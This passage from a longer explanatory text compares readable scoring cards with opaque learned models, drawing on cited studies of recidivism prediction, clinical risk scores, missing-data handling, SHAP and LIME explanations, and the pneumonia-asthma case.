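The best-known comparison outside medicine involves COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest whose formula is secret. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The outcome was whether later records showed that a defendant had reoffended within two years.

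COMPAS classified 65.4% of the defendants correctly. A logistic regression with two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions, classified 66.8% correctly. With seven inputs, a logistic regression reached 66.6% and a support vector machine, a learned model that can fit curves and interactions, reached 65.2%. About 45% of the defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would be correct for about 55% of them.

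Dressel and Farid contrasted their model's two inputs with the 137 that COMPAS collects. Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, replied that most of those 137 items assess a defendant's needs and that the risk score uses only six. If so, the study compared a two-input model with a six-input one, which makes their similar accuracy much less remarkable. The company also said the result confirmed that COMPAS predicts about as well as other accepted tools.

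The regression also had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to defendants from Broward County and tested it on others from the same county, whereas COMPAS was not built for that county alone. The share of correct classifications gives an unnecessary detention the same weight as a missed reoffender.

None of these objections justifies keeping the calculation secret. The defendants whom COMPAS scored could not check it, and they got no visible gain in accuracy. But the comparison is weak evidence about complicated models, since COMPAS may not be one. The support vector machine is better evidence because it used the same seven inputs as a regression, could combine them in any way, and was no more accurate.

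### What separates large gaps from small ones

When both models have the same inputs, the form of the model has usually mattered little. In the biopsy study, Basile and colleagues ran six methods on the full set of inputs before they built the card, using cross-validation on the Gothenburg patients. The random forest had a median AUROC of 0.95, and a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients had 0.94. The regression only adds up effects, yet it came within 0.01 of the forest, which suggests that most of the card's loss of 0.04 came from dropped inputs and banding. A regression without the penalty reached only 0.90, probably because it overfitted.

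Extra inputs do not always help. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted death within 28 days among patients with sepsis and liver injury. Their full model, a logistic regression with 31 inputs, had an AUROC of 0.763 on 229 patients at a Chinese hospital, and a regression with fewer inputs had 0.762. The full model had reached 0.850 on patients from the American database used for development, so AUROC fell far more with the change of hospital and patients than with the removal of inputs. In the GroupFasterRisk study, going from 10 to 15 measurements raised the AUROC on the eICU patients by 0.015, and another 25 measurements added only 0.005.

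The history of eCART suggests that trends over time are a more valuable input. The earlier eCARTv2 is a logistic regression that uses blood tests as well as vital signs. In the large validation study its AUROC was 0.775, only 0.009 above NEWS, and its lead on the later patients was 0.001. eCARTv5 scored 0.059 higher than eCARTv2. In one of the three health systems, the paper's table puts eCARTv2 slightly ahead, which contradicts the text. Blood tests in an additive model thus gained almost nothing over seven bedside observations. The large gain came with eCARTv5, which introduced boosted trees and a much longer list of inputs, including trends.

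Edelson and colleagues credit eCARTv5's lead to both its decision trees and its use of trends, but neither eCART paper tests the two separately. Two of the most influential inputs in eCARTv5 are the highest respiratory rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours. Nurses already record both measurements for NEWS, so a points score could include these highs and lows too. If much of eCARTv5's lead comes from these two inputs, such a score would recover that part of the lead without trees.

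Sample size probably explains part of the pattern too. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a random forest could need more than 20 times as many outcome events per candidate input as a logistic regression to perform stably. Churpek and colleagues trained eCARTv5 on 901,491 stays with 32,320 transfers to intensive care, or more than 300 transfers for each of its 97 inputs. The biopsy study had 154 diagnostic biopsies for dozens of candidate inputs, and the sepsis study had 301 cases. With so few events, a forest may not detect interactions that could improve its predictions, so a gap that is small in these studies could be larger in a national database.

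A hospital with enough records could separate these causes by fitting four models to the same patients: a card, a regression on the card's inputs before banding, boosted trees on those same inputs, and boosted trees on everything in the record. The difference in accuracy between the first and second models would measure the loss from banding and rounding. The difference between the second and third would measure the loss from adding up each input's effect separately, and the difference between the third and fourth would measure the value of the extra inputs. If most of the loss comes from banding and rounding, the hospital can add more bands, and if most comes from leaving out inputs, it can look for the one or two missing facts worth adding to the card.

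## What happens when inputs are missing

Adding a fact to a scorecard helps only if someone records that fact for each patient. Medical records have many gaps, and every model needs a way to handle them. Many learned models have one built in, while a scoring rule often leaves the user to decide how. Learned models therefore seem to have an advantage in tolerating missing data, separate from any gain in accuracy.

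Missing inputs cause different problems when a model is built and when it is used. The analysts who build it have thousands of records, know every patient's outcome and can spend weeks on the gaps. A doctor using it has one patient, whose outcome is still unknown, and needs an answer right away, so she can't use some of the methods that work well for the analysts.

### Why values are missing

Statisticians distinguish three ways a value can go missing. It is missing completely at random if the chance of a gap does not depend on the patient, as when a laboratory technician forgets to enter a result. It is missing at random if the chance depends only on facts in the record. For example, height might be missing more often for patients of a certain sex and weight, both of which are recorded. It is missing not at random if the chance depends on something outside the record, often the missing value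 itself. For example, a doctor may not order a test for lactate, a blood marker that rises in shock, if they expect the result to be normal. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) give these examples in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* and think that values in hospital records are often missing not at random.

Analysts usually cannot tell from the data whether values are missing at random, because checking would require the missing values. Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with the records of a breast-cancer trial in *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*. A blank for progesterone-receptor status could be a clerical error, or it could mean that the pathologist found the sample ambiguous, which might indicate something about the tumour.

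The missingness mechanism can change between building a model and using it, even when nothing changes in the hospital. Suppose the chance that a value is missing depends on whether the patient later dies. The analysts building the model have the deaths on file, so for them the value is missing at random. Doctors using the model don't yet know whether the patient will die, so for them the same value is missing not at random. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in a simulation discussed below.

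### Bounding the answer by hand

People can often use a scoring rule without filling in a missing input. Suppose a doctor acts when a patient's total is 5 points or more, and one blank item is worth either 0 or 3 points. If the recorded items add up to 2, 3 or 4 points, the decision depends on the blank item, so the doctor has a reason to find out its value. With 4 recorded points, for example, the total is either 4 or 7. If the recorded items add up to 1 point or less, the total cannot reach 5, and if they add up to 5 or more, she would act either way. In both cases she can leave the item blank.

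When several items are blank, the lowest possible total is the recorded points plus the minimum for each blank item, and the highest is the recorded points plus the maximum for each. A user can work out both totals in one pass down the card because each item's points don't depend on the others.

The same sum also bounds the risk. If nobody knows whether the 78-year-old woman in the CHADS₂ example has had a stroke, her risk is either 5.9% or 12.5%. If about a fifth of similar patients have had one, a reasonable single estimate is 0.8 × 5.9% + 0.2 × 12.5% = 7.2%.

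Sometimes the limits are too wide to help. On the first breast-lesion card, a woman of 64 with an oval lesion has 1 point before the margin is scored. Depending on the margin, her total could be −4, 1 or 3, so her estimated risk could be as low as 13.8% or as high as 57.6%. These limits apply only to the card's estimate, and if the card is badly calibrated, her real risk could lie outside them.

Someone with access to a learned model can do something similar by running it once for each plausible value of the missing input. The number of runs grows quickly because inputs that interact have to be varied together. Ten missing inputs with five plausible values each give nearly ten million combinations. A patient or lawyer without access to the model cannot do this.

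### What a model can do with a gap

The simplest rule for a card is to count a blank item as normal and give it no points. This is a sensible guess when doctors skip a test because they expect a normal result, but not when the laboratory lost the sample or the hospital keeps poor records. Gaps in the records may partly explain why the transfusion score described earlier missed a larger share of patients in Boston than in the Bronx. Counting a blank as abnormal avoids missed cases but causes more false alarms. Cautious defaults in chatbot guardrails involve the same trade-off.

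Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. The crudest version uses the average or the most common value. For a yes-or-no risk factor, that is usually "absent", so the result is the same as counting the item as normal. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other inputs. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each missing one, producing several complete copies of the data. The analyst fits the model to each copy and averages the coefficients.

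Missing inputs need separate thought when a model is developed and when it is used. When multiple imputation is used during development, the program that draws the missing values has to use the outcome as an input, because otherwise the drawn values are less closely related to the outcome than real ones would be. A doctor using the model does not yet know the outcome, so she cannot fill in missing values with the same program.

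Another option is to give the model a missingness indicator, an extra input that records that a value was not observed. On a card this would be a line such as "lactate not measured: −1 point". Anyone can read the line, but if a normal lactate is worth 0 points, the patient's score oddly rises by a point when a doctor orders the test and the result is normal.

Gradient-boosted trees can learn where to send patients with a missing value. Suppose a tree splits patients by whether their lactate is above 2. In the training data, 30% of patients with lactate above 2 died, compared with 8% of those with lactate of 2 or below and 3% of those with no result. The program tries sending the patients without a result down each branch and keeps the choice with the smaller error, which here puts them with the low-lactate group. It repeats this at every split that uses lactate, and the choice may differ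 between splits, so a missing result need not be equivalent to any particular lactate level. If every training patient had a result, the program has no data from which to learn the branch, and later patients without a result are sent down one chosen without evidence.

Pattern submodels use a separate model for each combination of available inputs, so missing values don't have to be guessed. Two inputs need four models: one for both inputs, one for each input alone, and one for neither. Each model can be a readable card, but a rule with 12 items would need 2¹², or 4,096, cards, and most combinations would have too few patients to fit a model. A hospital could still print two or three cards for the most common situations, such as one with blood tests and one without.

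Tsvetanova and colleagues tested combinations of these methods. They simulated 100,000 patients to build logistic regressions and another 100,000 to test them. The models used two predictors, one of which had missing values. Across 600 scenarios, the researchers varied why values were missing, what share were missing and the strength of the effects. If the doctor will always have every input, they recommend multiple imputation, with the outcome included, for both building and testing the model. If some inputs may be missing, they recommend building and testing it with the same imputation method the doctor will use.

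In the simulation, models lost calibration when users filled gaps with the average or most common value, unless the models had been built with that same method. A team that builds a scorecard with multiple imputation and then tells doctors to score blanks as zero should therefore expect some of the printed risks to be wrong. The simulation also showed that when the chance of a gap depended on the missing value itself, every method of handling gaps in the test data gave a biased estimate of how the model would perform with complete inputs.

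### A comparison in intensive care

Digitale and colleagues compared methods for handling missing values, using records of 1,220 periods on a ventilator from a children's intensive care unit in San Francisco. The main task was to predict whether doctors would successfully remove a child's breathing tube about 12 hours later. They divided the records into four-hour windows, in which 18% of all values were missing and white-cell counts were missing 77% of the time. They filled every gap to make a complete dataset, then deleted values under different mechanisms to make 300 incomplete ones, so they could compare each imputed value with the one they had deleted.

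Carrying the last recorded value forward was generally the best way to fill in missing values. It had the smallest imputation error in every scenario, and predictions made with it were on average 1.3% better than those made with other imputation methods. Boosted trees that handled missing values themselves did almost as well on one of the two main measures and reasonably well on the other. Multiple imputation with random forests gave the highest AUROC until about 36% of the values were missing, after which carrying the last value forward did better. The amount of missing data affected accuracy more than the reason it was missing.

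A nurse can also apply the winning method by hand, and an outsider can check it. It worked well with a linear model too, so the result doesn't particularly favour tree models. But the method suits a unit where staff measure most things every few hours, and a three-year-old cholesterol result would be a much weaker guide. The researchers had also filled some of the original gaps with neighbouring values, which favours this method, but it was still among the best when they looked only at values that were actually recorded.

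### A regression that gives no answer

PREDICT v3 estimates survival after treatment for early breast cancer. It is a survival regression rather than a points card, and it gives no estimate if certain inputs are missing. Pilgram and colleagues tested it on 1,514 women randomly set aside from the MA.27 trial, and repeated the split ten times. In each split, PREDICT gave no estimate for between 361 and 391 of the women (23.8% to 25.8%). Tumour grade alone was missing for about 22% of the women in the trial, which probably explains most of the failures.

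The researchers also used the rest of the trial data to train an XGBoost model and a random survival forest, which is a random forest for time until an event. Both can handle missing inputs and gave every woman an estimate. An ensemble combined their predictions with those of a PREDICT v3 model refitted to the trial. The table gives calibration errors for five-year survival in percentage points.

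| Model | AUROC, women PREDICT v3 could score | AUROC, women it could not | Calibration error, could score | Calibration error, could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT v3 | 0.738 | no estimate | 4.2 | no estimate |
| PREDICT v3, refitted | 0.799 | no estimate | 0.5 | no estimate |
| Random survival forest | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| XGBoost | 0.802 | 0.745 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Ensemble | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

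The forest ranked women with missing inputs nearly as well as the original PREDICT v3 ranked women with complete inputs, and it was better calibrated. For women with missing inputs, it is clearly more useful than no score. The ensemble's AUROC still fell by 0.084. Pilgram and colleagues call the loss of accuracy very small, but it is larger than the difference between eCARTv5 and NEWS. The figures are also very uncertain, because only 2.5% of the women in the trial died of breast cancer within the observation period. Each group that PREDICT v3 could not score probably contained about nine of these deaths.

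The refitted regression did about as well as XGBoost on the women it could score, and was much better calibrated. The learned models' advantage here was that they had a rule for handling missing inputs. A regression's developers could supply one too, for instance by imputing tumour grade or publishing a second version that doesn't use it.

The trial did not record some inputs that PREDICT v3 requires, such as the type of chemotherapy. The researchers made assumptions about these inputs, and PREDICT v3's predictions changed substantially when the researchers made those assumptions more optimistic or pessimistic. The learned models' predictions hardly changed, probably because the researchers had trained them on the inputs that the trial did record. The learned models therefore also could not use the missing inputs to improve their predictions.

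### Fewer inputs, slightly better results

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury*, built a model on 2,677 heart patients in Dali, China, and tested it on 1,539 at a hospital in Baoshan. It predicts kidney injury after an X-ray of the heart's arteries that uses an injected dye. One of its eight inputs, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar), was missing for 44.3% of patients in Dali and 82.6% in Baoshan.

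XGBoost could have learned which branch to use for missing values, but the researchers replaced them with the Dali median before training. They therefore assigned an HbA1c of around 6.6% to about 1,270 Baoshan patients, although the median among Baoshan patients who had the test was 6.0%.

| Inputs to the XGBoost model | AUROC in Baoshan |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.819 |
| Without HbA1c | 0.821 |
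| Also without fibrinogen and uric acid | 0.821 |
| Also without use of certain blood-pressure drugs | 0.832 |

The last model uses only age, two blood tests of kidney function and the percentage of lymphocytes among white blood cells. Its AUROC was 0.013 higher than that of the eight-input model (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.024). Nearly all the gain came from dropping the drugs, while removing the poorly recorded tests (HbA1c, fibrinogen and uric acid) raised the AUROC by only 0.002. In Dali, 30% of patients took the drugs, compared with 43% in Baoshan. Doctors at the two hospitals may have prescribed them to different kinds of patient, so that the pattern learned in Dali did not hold in Baoshan.

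Poor estimates of HbA1c did little harm to the predictions because the model barely used it, ranking it last of the eight inputs in importance. An analyst who wants a scorecard that tolerates missing inputs should therefore try leaving out any input that is often missing, and keep it only if accuracy on new patients clearly falls without it.

### Putting the gaps on the card

*Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and explicitly uses the fact that an input is missing. Its method, M-GAM, starts from an additive model in which each input contributes points through a series of cut-offs, much like a scorecard with fractional points. The model can also add or subtract points when an input is missing, and change the points given for a second input when the first is missing. For example, low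 blood pressure might be worth 2 points normally and 3 when there is no lactate result, because blood pressure then has to supply some of the information that lactate would have given.

The result is easier to follow than a model with imputed inputs. Suppose a program fills in a missing third input as the first plus twice the second. The first input then affects the prediction twice, once through its own points and once through the imputed value, and a person disputing the prediction has to check both routes. With multiple imputation, there may be ten such routes to average.

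The extra lines could make the model unreadable. Even with only one cut-off for each of 23 inputs, there are 552 possible lines. M-GAM limits how many it uses by adding a fixed penalty for each one, as RiskSLIM does for each input.

McTavish and colleagues also prove that filling a gap with the true value can make predictions worse. In a version of their example, a model given the true values of all the inputs predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time because of noise, but a model that uses only whether one particular input is missing is right 90% of the time. Filling the gap removes that information. The example is artificial, but a doctor's decision to order a test can carry information that the test result does not.

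On four real datasets, no alternative was substantially more accurate than M-GAM, including random forests and boosted trees with imputation. On credit records from FICO, M-GAM needed only about 20 non-zero coefficients. When the researchers deleted further values in a way that depended on the outcome, M-GAM became much more accurate than additive models with imputation. Because they deliberately made the missing values informative, this experiment shows what M-GAM can do in such cases but doesn't measure how often they occur.

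### Avoiding inputs that are likely to be missing

Missingness-avoiding learning tries to ask for a value only when it is likely to be there. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, define a model's missingness reliance as the share of cases in which it has to use at least one missing or filled-in value. Their training programs minimise

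prediction error + α × missingness reliance,

where a larger α makes the model avoid gaps more strongly.

Decision trees suit this idea because they need only the inputs on one path. In an example on cognitive impairment, an ordinary tree first uses an MRI scan, which 77% of patients have not had. It has an AUROC of 0.74 and a reliance of 77%. The missingness-avoiding tree starts with a short memory and thinking test and uses the scan only if the test result is poor, in which case doctors have usually ordered one. Its AUROC is 0.73 and its reliance is zero.

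A linear model cannot do this because it adds up the same inputs for everyone. The program can only make the model drop inputs that are often missing, using a version of the L1 penalty that is larger for coefficients on those inputs. A points card has the same limitation unless someone splits it into stages.

The table gives test AUROC, followed by missingness reliance. The outcomes are a change of diagnosis in people with suspected dementia, failure to repay credit, above-median life expectancy, and high blood pressure.

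| Model | Dementia | Credit | Life expectancy | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.720, 64% | 0.791, 75% | 0.987, 63% | 0.851, 100% |
| Missingness-avoiding regression | 0.684, 12% | 0.758, 6% | 0.977, 21% | 0.845, 0.4% |
| Decision tree | 0.727, 12% | 0.738, 6% | 0.922, 18% | 0.823, 0.1% |
| Missingness-avoiding tree | 0.741, 0.1% | 0.738, 6% | 0.897, 12% | 0.824, 0% |
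| XGBoost | 0.790, 61% | 0.784, 69% | 0.982, 56% | 0.848, 96% |
| Missingness-avoiding boosted trees | 0.785, 2% | 0.756, 6% | 0.959, 17% | 0.832, 0.3% |
| M-GAM with indicators | 0.697, 15% | 0.779, 42% | 0.982, 49% | 0.840, 28% |

Avoiding missing inputs lowered AUROC by 0.006 to 0.036 for the regression and by 0.005 to 0.028 for the boosted trees. An avoided input may matter little when other inputs can substitute for it, as in the blood-pressure data. Surveys in different years had used different equipment and recorded the readings as separate inputs. As a result, the ordinary regression used at least one missing value for every person, while the missingness-avoiding regression relied on substitute inputs.

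Stempfle and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as comparable because most of their confidence intervals overlap, but overlap is a weak test with only five random splits. They also deliberately traded accuracy for low reliance by selecting the model with the lowest reliance among those that reached 95% of the best AUROC. This rule may have reduced the performance of M-GAM, which did much worse than XGBoost on the dementia data.

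### When doctors change which tests they order

A learned model can return an estimate for almost any record, but the estimate may be poor. In Baoshan, the kidney-injury model predicted an average risk of 2.0% for the 697 patients in its lowest risk group, but 4.9% of them had a kidney injury. The breast-cancer models were also miscalibrated in another trial, TEAM, whose patients had more advanced disease. The original PREDICT v3 had a calibration error of 3.4 percentage points there, compared with 6.1 to 7.9 for the models trained or refitted on MA.27. Missing data may not have caused either error, but both show that a model can give confident estimates for patients unlike those it was trained on.

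Missing results can also mislead a model that has learned from doctors' decisions about testing, if the reason the results are missing changes. Suppose doctors on a ward order a lactate test only for the 200 patients in every 1,000 who look ill. Of these, 60 deteriorate (30%), compared with 16 of the other 800 (2%). The model learns that a patient without a result has a 2% risk. The hospital then starts testing everyone, and the laboratory loses one sample in 20 at random. The patients without a result now have the average risk of 76 in 1,000, or 7.6%, but the model still predicts 2%.

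The model also makes the opposite mistake. A normal result used to come from a patient a doctor was worried about, but now it usually comes from someone who looks well. If the model learned that tested patients are sicker, whatever the result, its estimates for these people will be too high. These errors occur even though neither the patients' health nor the meaning of lactate has changed.

The two Chinese hospitals show a small difference of this kind. In Dali, where 56% of patients had an HbA1c result, kidney injury occurred in 12.3% of those with a result and 10.0% of those without. In Baoshan, only 17% had a result, and the figures were 20.9% and 14.7%. The risk was therefore about 1.2 times as high in patients with a result in Dali, and 1.4 times as high in Baoshan. Doctors in Baoshan may have reserved the test for sicker patients, but the difference between the two ratios is small enough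 to be chance. Zhao and colleagues did not use an indicator for missing results, so the difference could not directly distort their model's predictions.

Tsvetanova and colleagues studied this change more systematically by simulating missingness mechanisms that differed between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. The methods that gave biased results when the mechanism stayed the same tended to give them when it changed too. Refitting the imputation models on the new data reduced the bias somewhat but did not remove it. The simulation covered only logistic regressions, so it cannot show how much accuracy boosted trees would lose.

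The other comparisons also tested models only on data with the same pattern of gaps as the training data, although Digitale, McTavish, Stempfle and their colleagues all warn that changes in missingness could harm a model in use. Their evidence that learned models cope well with gaps therefore applies to hospitals where testing habits stay the same. Digitale and colleagues left missingness indicators out of their comparison partly because changes in practice can make them unreliable. They advise hospitals that rely on a model's own handling of gaps to monitor which values are missing.

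Such monitoring is easy because it needs no outcome data. A rise in missing HbA1c results from 44% to 83% would show up within weeks, long before there were enough kidney injuries to reveal poor calibration. A card that scores blanks as zero needs the same monitoring, because it would also underestimate the risk of patients whose lactate samples went missing. But the doctor filling in the card sees the blank line and can work out how many points the missing result might add, whereas a boosted model may show her only a risk of 2%.

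## What an inspectable rule lets people check

A doctor who works out how many points a missing result could add is auditing the scoring card. An outsider with the same card can also check every decision it could lead to.

### Five checks on a small card

Suppose a hospital uses this invented card for pneumonia patients, admitting anyone with 4 or more points and treating everyone else at home.

| Fact about the patient | Points |
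|---|---|
| Age 70 or over | 2 |
| 30 or more breaths a minute | 3 |
| New confusion | 2 |
| Low blood pressure | 3 |
| History of asthma | −1 |

The simplest check is to recompute a decision. A woman of 74 with asthma arrives confused, but her breathing and blood pressure are normal. She has 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 points, so the hospital sends her home. If her recorded total is different, someone added the points incorrectly or got a fact about her wrong.

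An auditor can also list every combination of the card's five yes-or-no facts. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 21 of them lead to admission.

With this list, the auditor can test whether adding a danger sign ever sends home a patient whom the hospital would otherwise admit. For each fact, the list contains 16 pairs of patients who differ only in that fact. The first four facts pass the test in every pair, but asthma fails in one. A confused patient of 70 or over with no other danger sign has 4 points without asthma and is admitted, but has 3 points with asthma and is sent home. The auditor might suspect this problem from the minus sign on the card, but the list identifies the patients it affects.

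People can also check which facts would change the outcome. The hospital would have admitted the 74-year-old woman if she had not had asthma, or if she had been breathing fast or had low blood pressure. A man with all four danger signs and no asthma has 10 points, so no single wrong entry could have changed his result.

Finally, the hospital can correct one item without retraining the model. Giving asthma 0 points changes one of the 32 decisions. Giving it 1 point changes three, because the hospital would then also admit people with asthma whose only other sign is fast breathing or low blood pressure. The correction may leave the other points slightly wrong, since the regression estimated them all together. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that checks whether a hand-edited additive model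 is still in the Rashomon set and, if not, finds a nearby model that is.

Anyone allowed to query an opaque model with five yes-or-no inputs could run the same 32 cases. Running every case is impossible for a model with 97 inputs, such as eCARTv5, or for a points card with 97 lines. But an auditor could still read the card's 97 numbers and find every danger sign that lowers the risk score.

Developers can also prevent an opaque model from predicting a lower risk when a danger sign is added. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained XGBoost on 68,345 men with prostate cancer to predict survival for ten years after treatment. The model's predicted survival sometimes rose as the cancer became more advanced. After surveying five clinicians, the researchers constrained the model never to predict better survival when any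 of nine inputs, such as age or tumour stage, increased. The AUROC was 0.77 with and without these constraints. The constraints remove one fault an auditor would look for, but only for inputs that someone thought to constrain.

### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Analysts often use a separate program to estimate how much each input contributed to an opaque model's prediction. The best-known are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

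LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a short linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the real patient. Its coefficients are the explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a different random set of copies can give a different explanation for the same patient, and that the linear model may not match the opaque one. The explanation also depends on how quickly the weights fall as the copies become less like the original record. In the exclusive-or fraud example, LIME would give both facts a large coefficient if it counted almost only the nearest copies, and coefficients near zero if it counted all copies equally. SHAP was more stable than LIME in the experiments in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

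SHAP starts from the model's average output over all cases and reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, recording how much each one moves the average. Because the order matters, it averages over all possible orders. For a model with m inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (m − |S| − 1)!/m!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have the patient's values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Unlike LIME's coefficients, the scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the overall average. With many inputs there are too many sets to go through, so the program usually estimates the scores.

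Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a tiny model for which even the exact scores mislead.

| Fact A | Fact B | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| no | no | −0.5 |

A person with both facts gets an output of 1 because she has A, and she would still get 1 without B. The average output over the four cases is 0.75. If SHAP reveals A first, the average rises to 1 and stays there, so A contributes 0.25 and B contributes nothing. If it reveals B first, the average rises to 1.25 and then falls to 1, so B contributes 0.5 and A contributes −0.25. Averaged over the two orders, A scores 0 and B scores 0.25.

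SHAP thus gives no importance to the only fact that could have changed her result. B's score comes from people without A, for whom B matters a lot. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled (Extended Version)* (2025) builds further examples the same way, choosing the outputs in regions irrelevant to the prediction so that the scores are wrong. SHAP correctly describes averages over other people, but a person disputing a decision wants to know what would have changed her own result.

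These models are artificial, and it is unclear how often SHAP misleads in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings of inputs with those of their own program, nuSHAP, which gives an input credit only if fixing it helps to guarantee the prediction. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking), the average overlap was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They report essentially no correlation between the two programs, but the iris result contradicts this. Low overlap also shows only that the programs define importance differently.

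A points card doesn't have this problem. If the inputs are independent, an item's SHAP score is the patient's points for that item minus the average points people get for it. SHAP is therefore most reliable on models that people can already understand without it.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The minus sign for asthma on the invented card comes from a real case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

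The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides for a later talk, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and 20% of those with asthma would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care. A model trained on the records learns the 5% rate and so scores asthma patients as lower risk than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would then deny them the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

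The researchers could have repaired the neural network, for example by removing asthma from its inputs. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. It might also have rated pregnant women as low risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but which they could correct by changing one coefficient.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible readable model to 9,847 patients from the project. It sums values from 46 curves, one for each input, and ten heat maps, each for a pair of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. On 4,352 other patients, the model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic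 regression. The result fits Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate, although a model with 56 graphs is much more complex than a points card.

An odd curve in the heart rate graph also led the researchers to find that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered 0 for every normal or unmeasured heart rate.

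The rule-learning program of the 1990s produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. In his AAAS abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana writes that he believes the neural network had learned those patterns too, without anyone knowing. If so, correcting it only for asthma would have left other patients in danger. A readable model can reveal problems in the data, but an opaque model trained on the same data may have others that the readable model doesn't show.

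Testing on held-out patients would not have caught the error, because those patients had received the same care. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that a model scores better on this test if it predicts that asthma lowers the risk. He considers the unrepaired model good for a health insurer, which needs to know what happens under usual care, but not for treatment decisions. Correcting the asthma points may therefore lower the measured AUROC while making the model safer. For the same reason, an edited model's place in the Rashomon set does not show whether the edit is medically right.

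The correction depended on doctors who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Where medical knowledge is more limited, people can come up with a false explanation for a readable curve. In the newer model, predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jumps may be due to retirement or a change in how doctors treat the very old, but they also warn that such details may be noise or reflect other variables.

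### Do people catch more mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a readable model helps the people who use it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The model had either two or eight inputs, but both versions predicted the same prices for the apartments used in the comparisons.

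In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs. All groups would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who did not. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels.

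In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth experiment returned to the original order. Once again, people who saw the coefficients corrected the mistake less, but the difference was not significant when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest that software should flag unusual cases and that users should make their own estimate first.

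These participants were pricing one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the formula. The researchers, who were looking for faults, designed the unusual apartments by reading the coefficients and noticing how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom. The experiments are therefore good evidence that we shouldn't expect a busy user to catch a card's mistakes, but they provide little evidence about whether an auditor would catch them by examining the whole card before anyone uses it.

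Vallon and colleagues tested experts using SHAP charts rather than a readable rule. After watching a ten-minute training video and answering questions to check that they understood the charts, six clinicians each judged 36 prostate-cancer patients. For each patient, they saw two charts of the five most important inputs, one from a model with the medical constraints described above and one from a model without them, and chose the prediction they thought was better. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance.

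The clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two models' SHAP scores differed more (p = 0.031), and the researchers take this as first evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart. That reading is generous, because there were only six clinicians and they chose the constrained model less than half the time overall. The task may also have been nearly impossible. A chart for one patient cannot show whether predicted survival would rise if his cancer were more advanced. A scoring card lists the points for each stage, so anyone could check this.

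### Faults that a readable rule can still have

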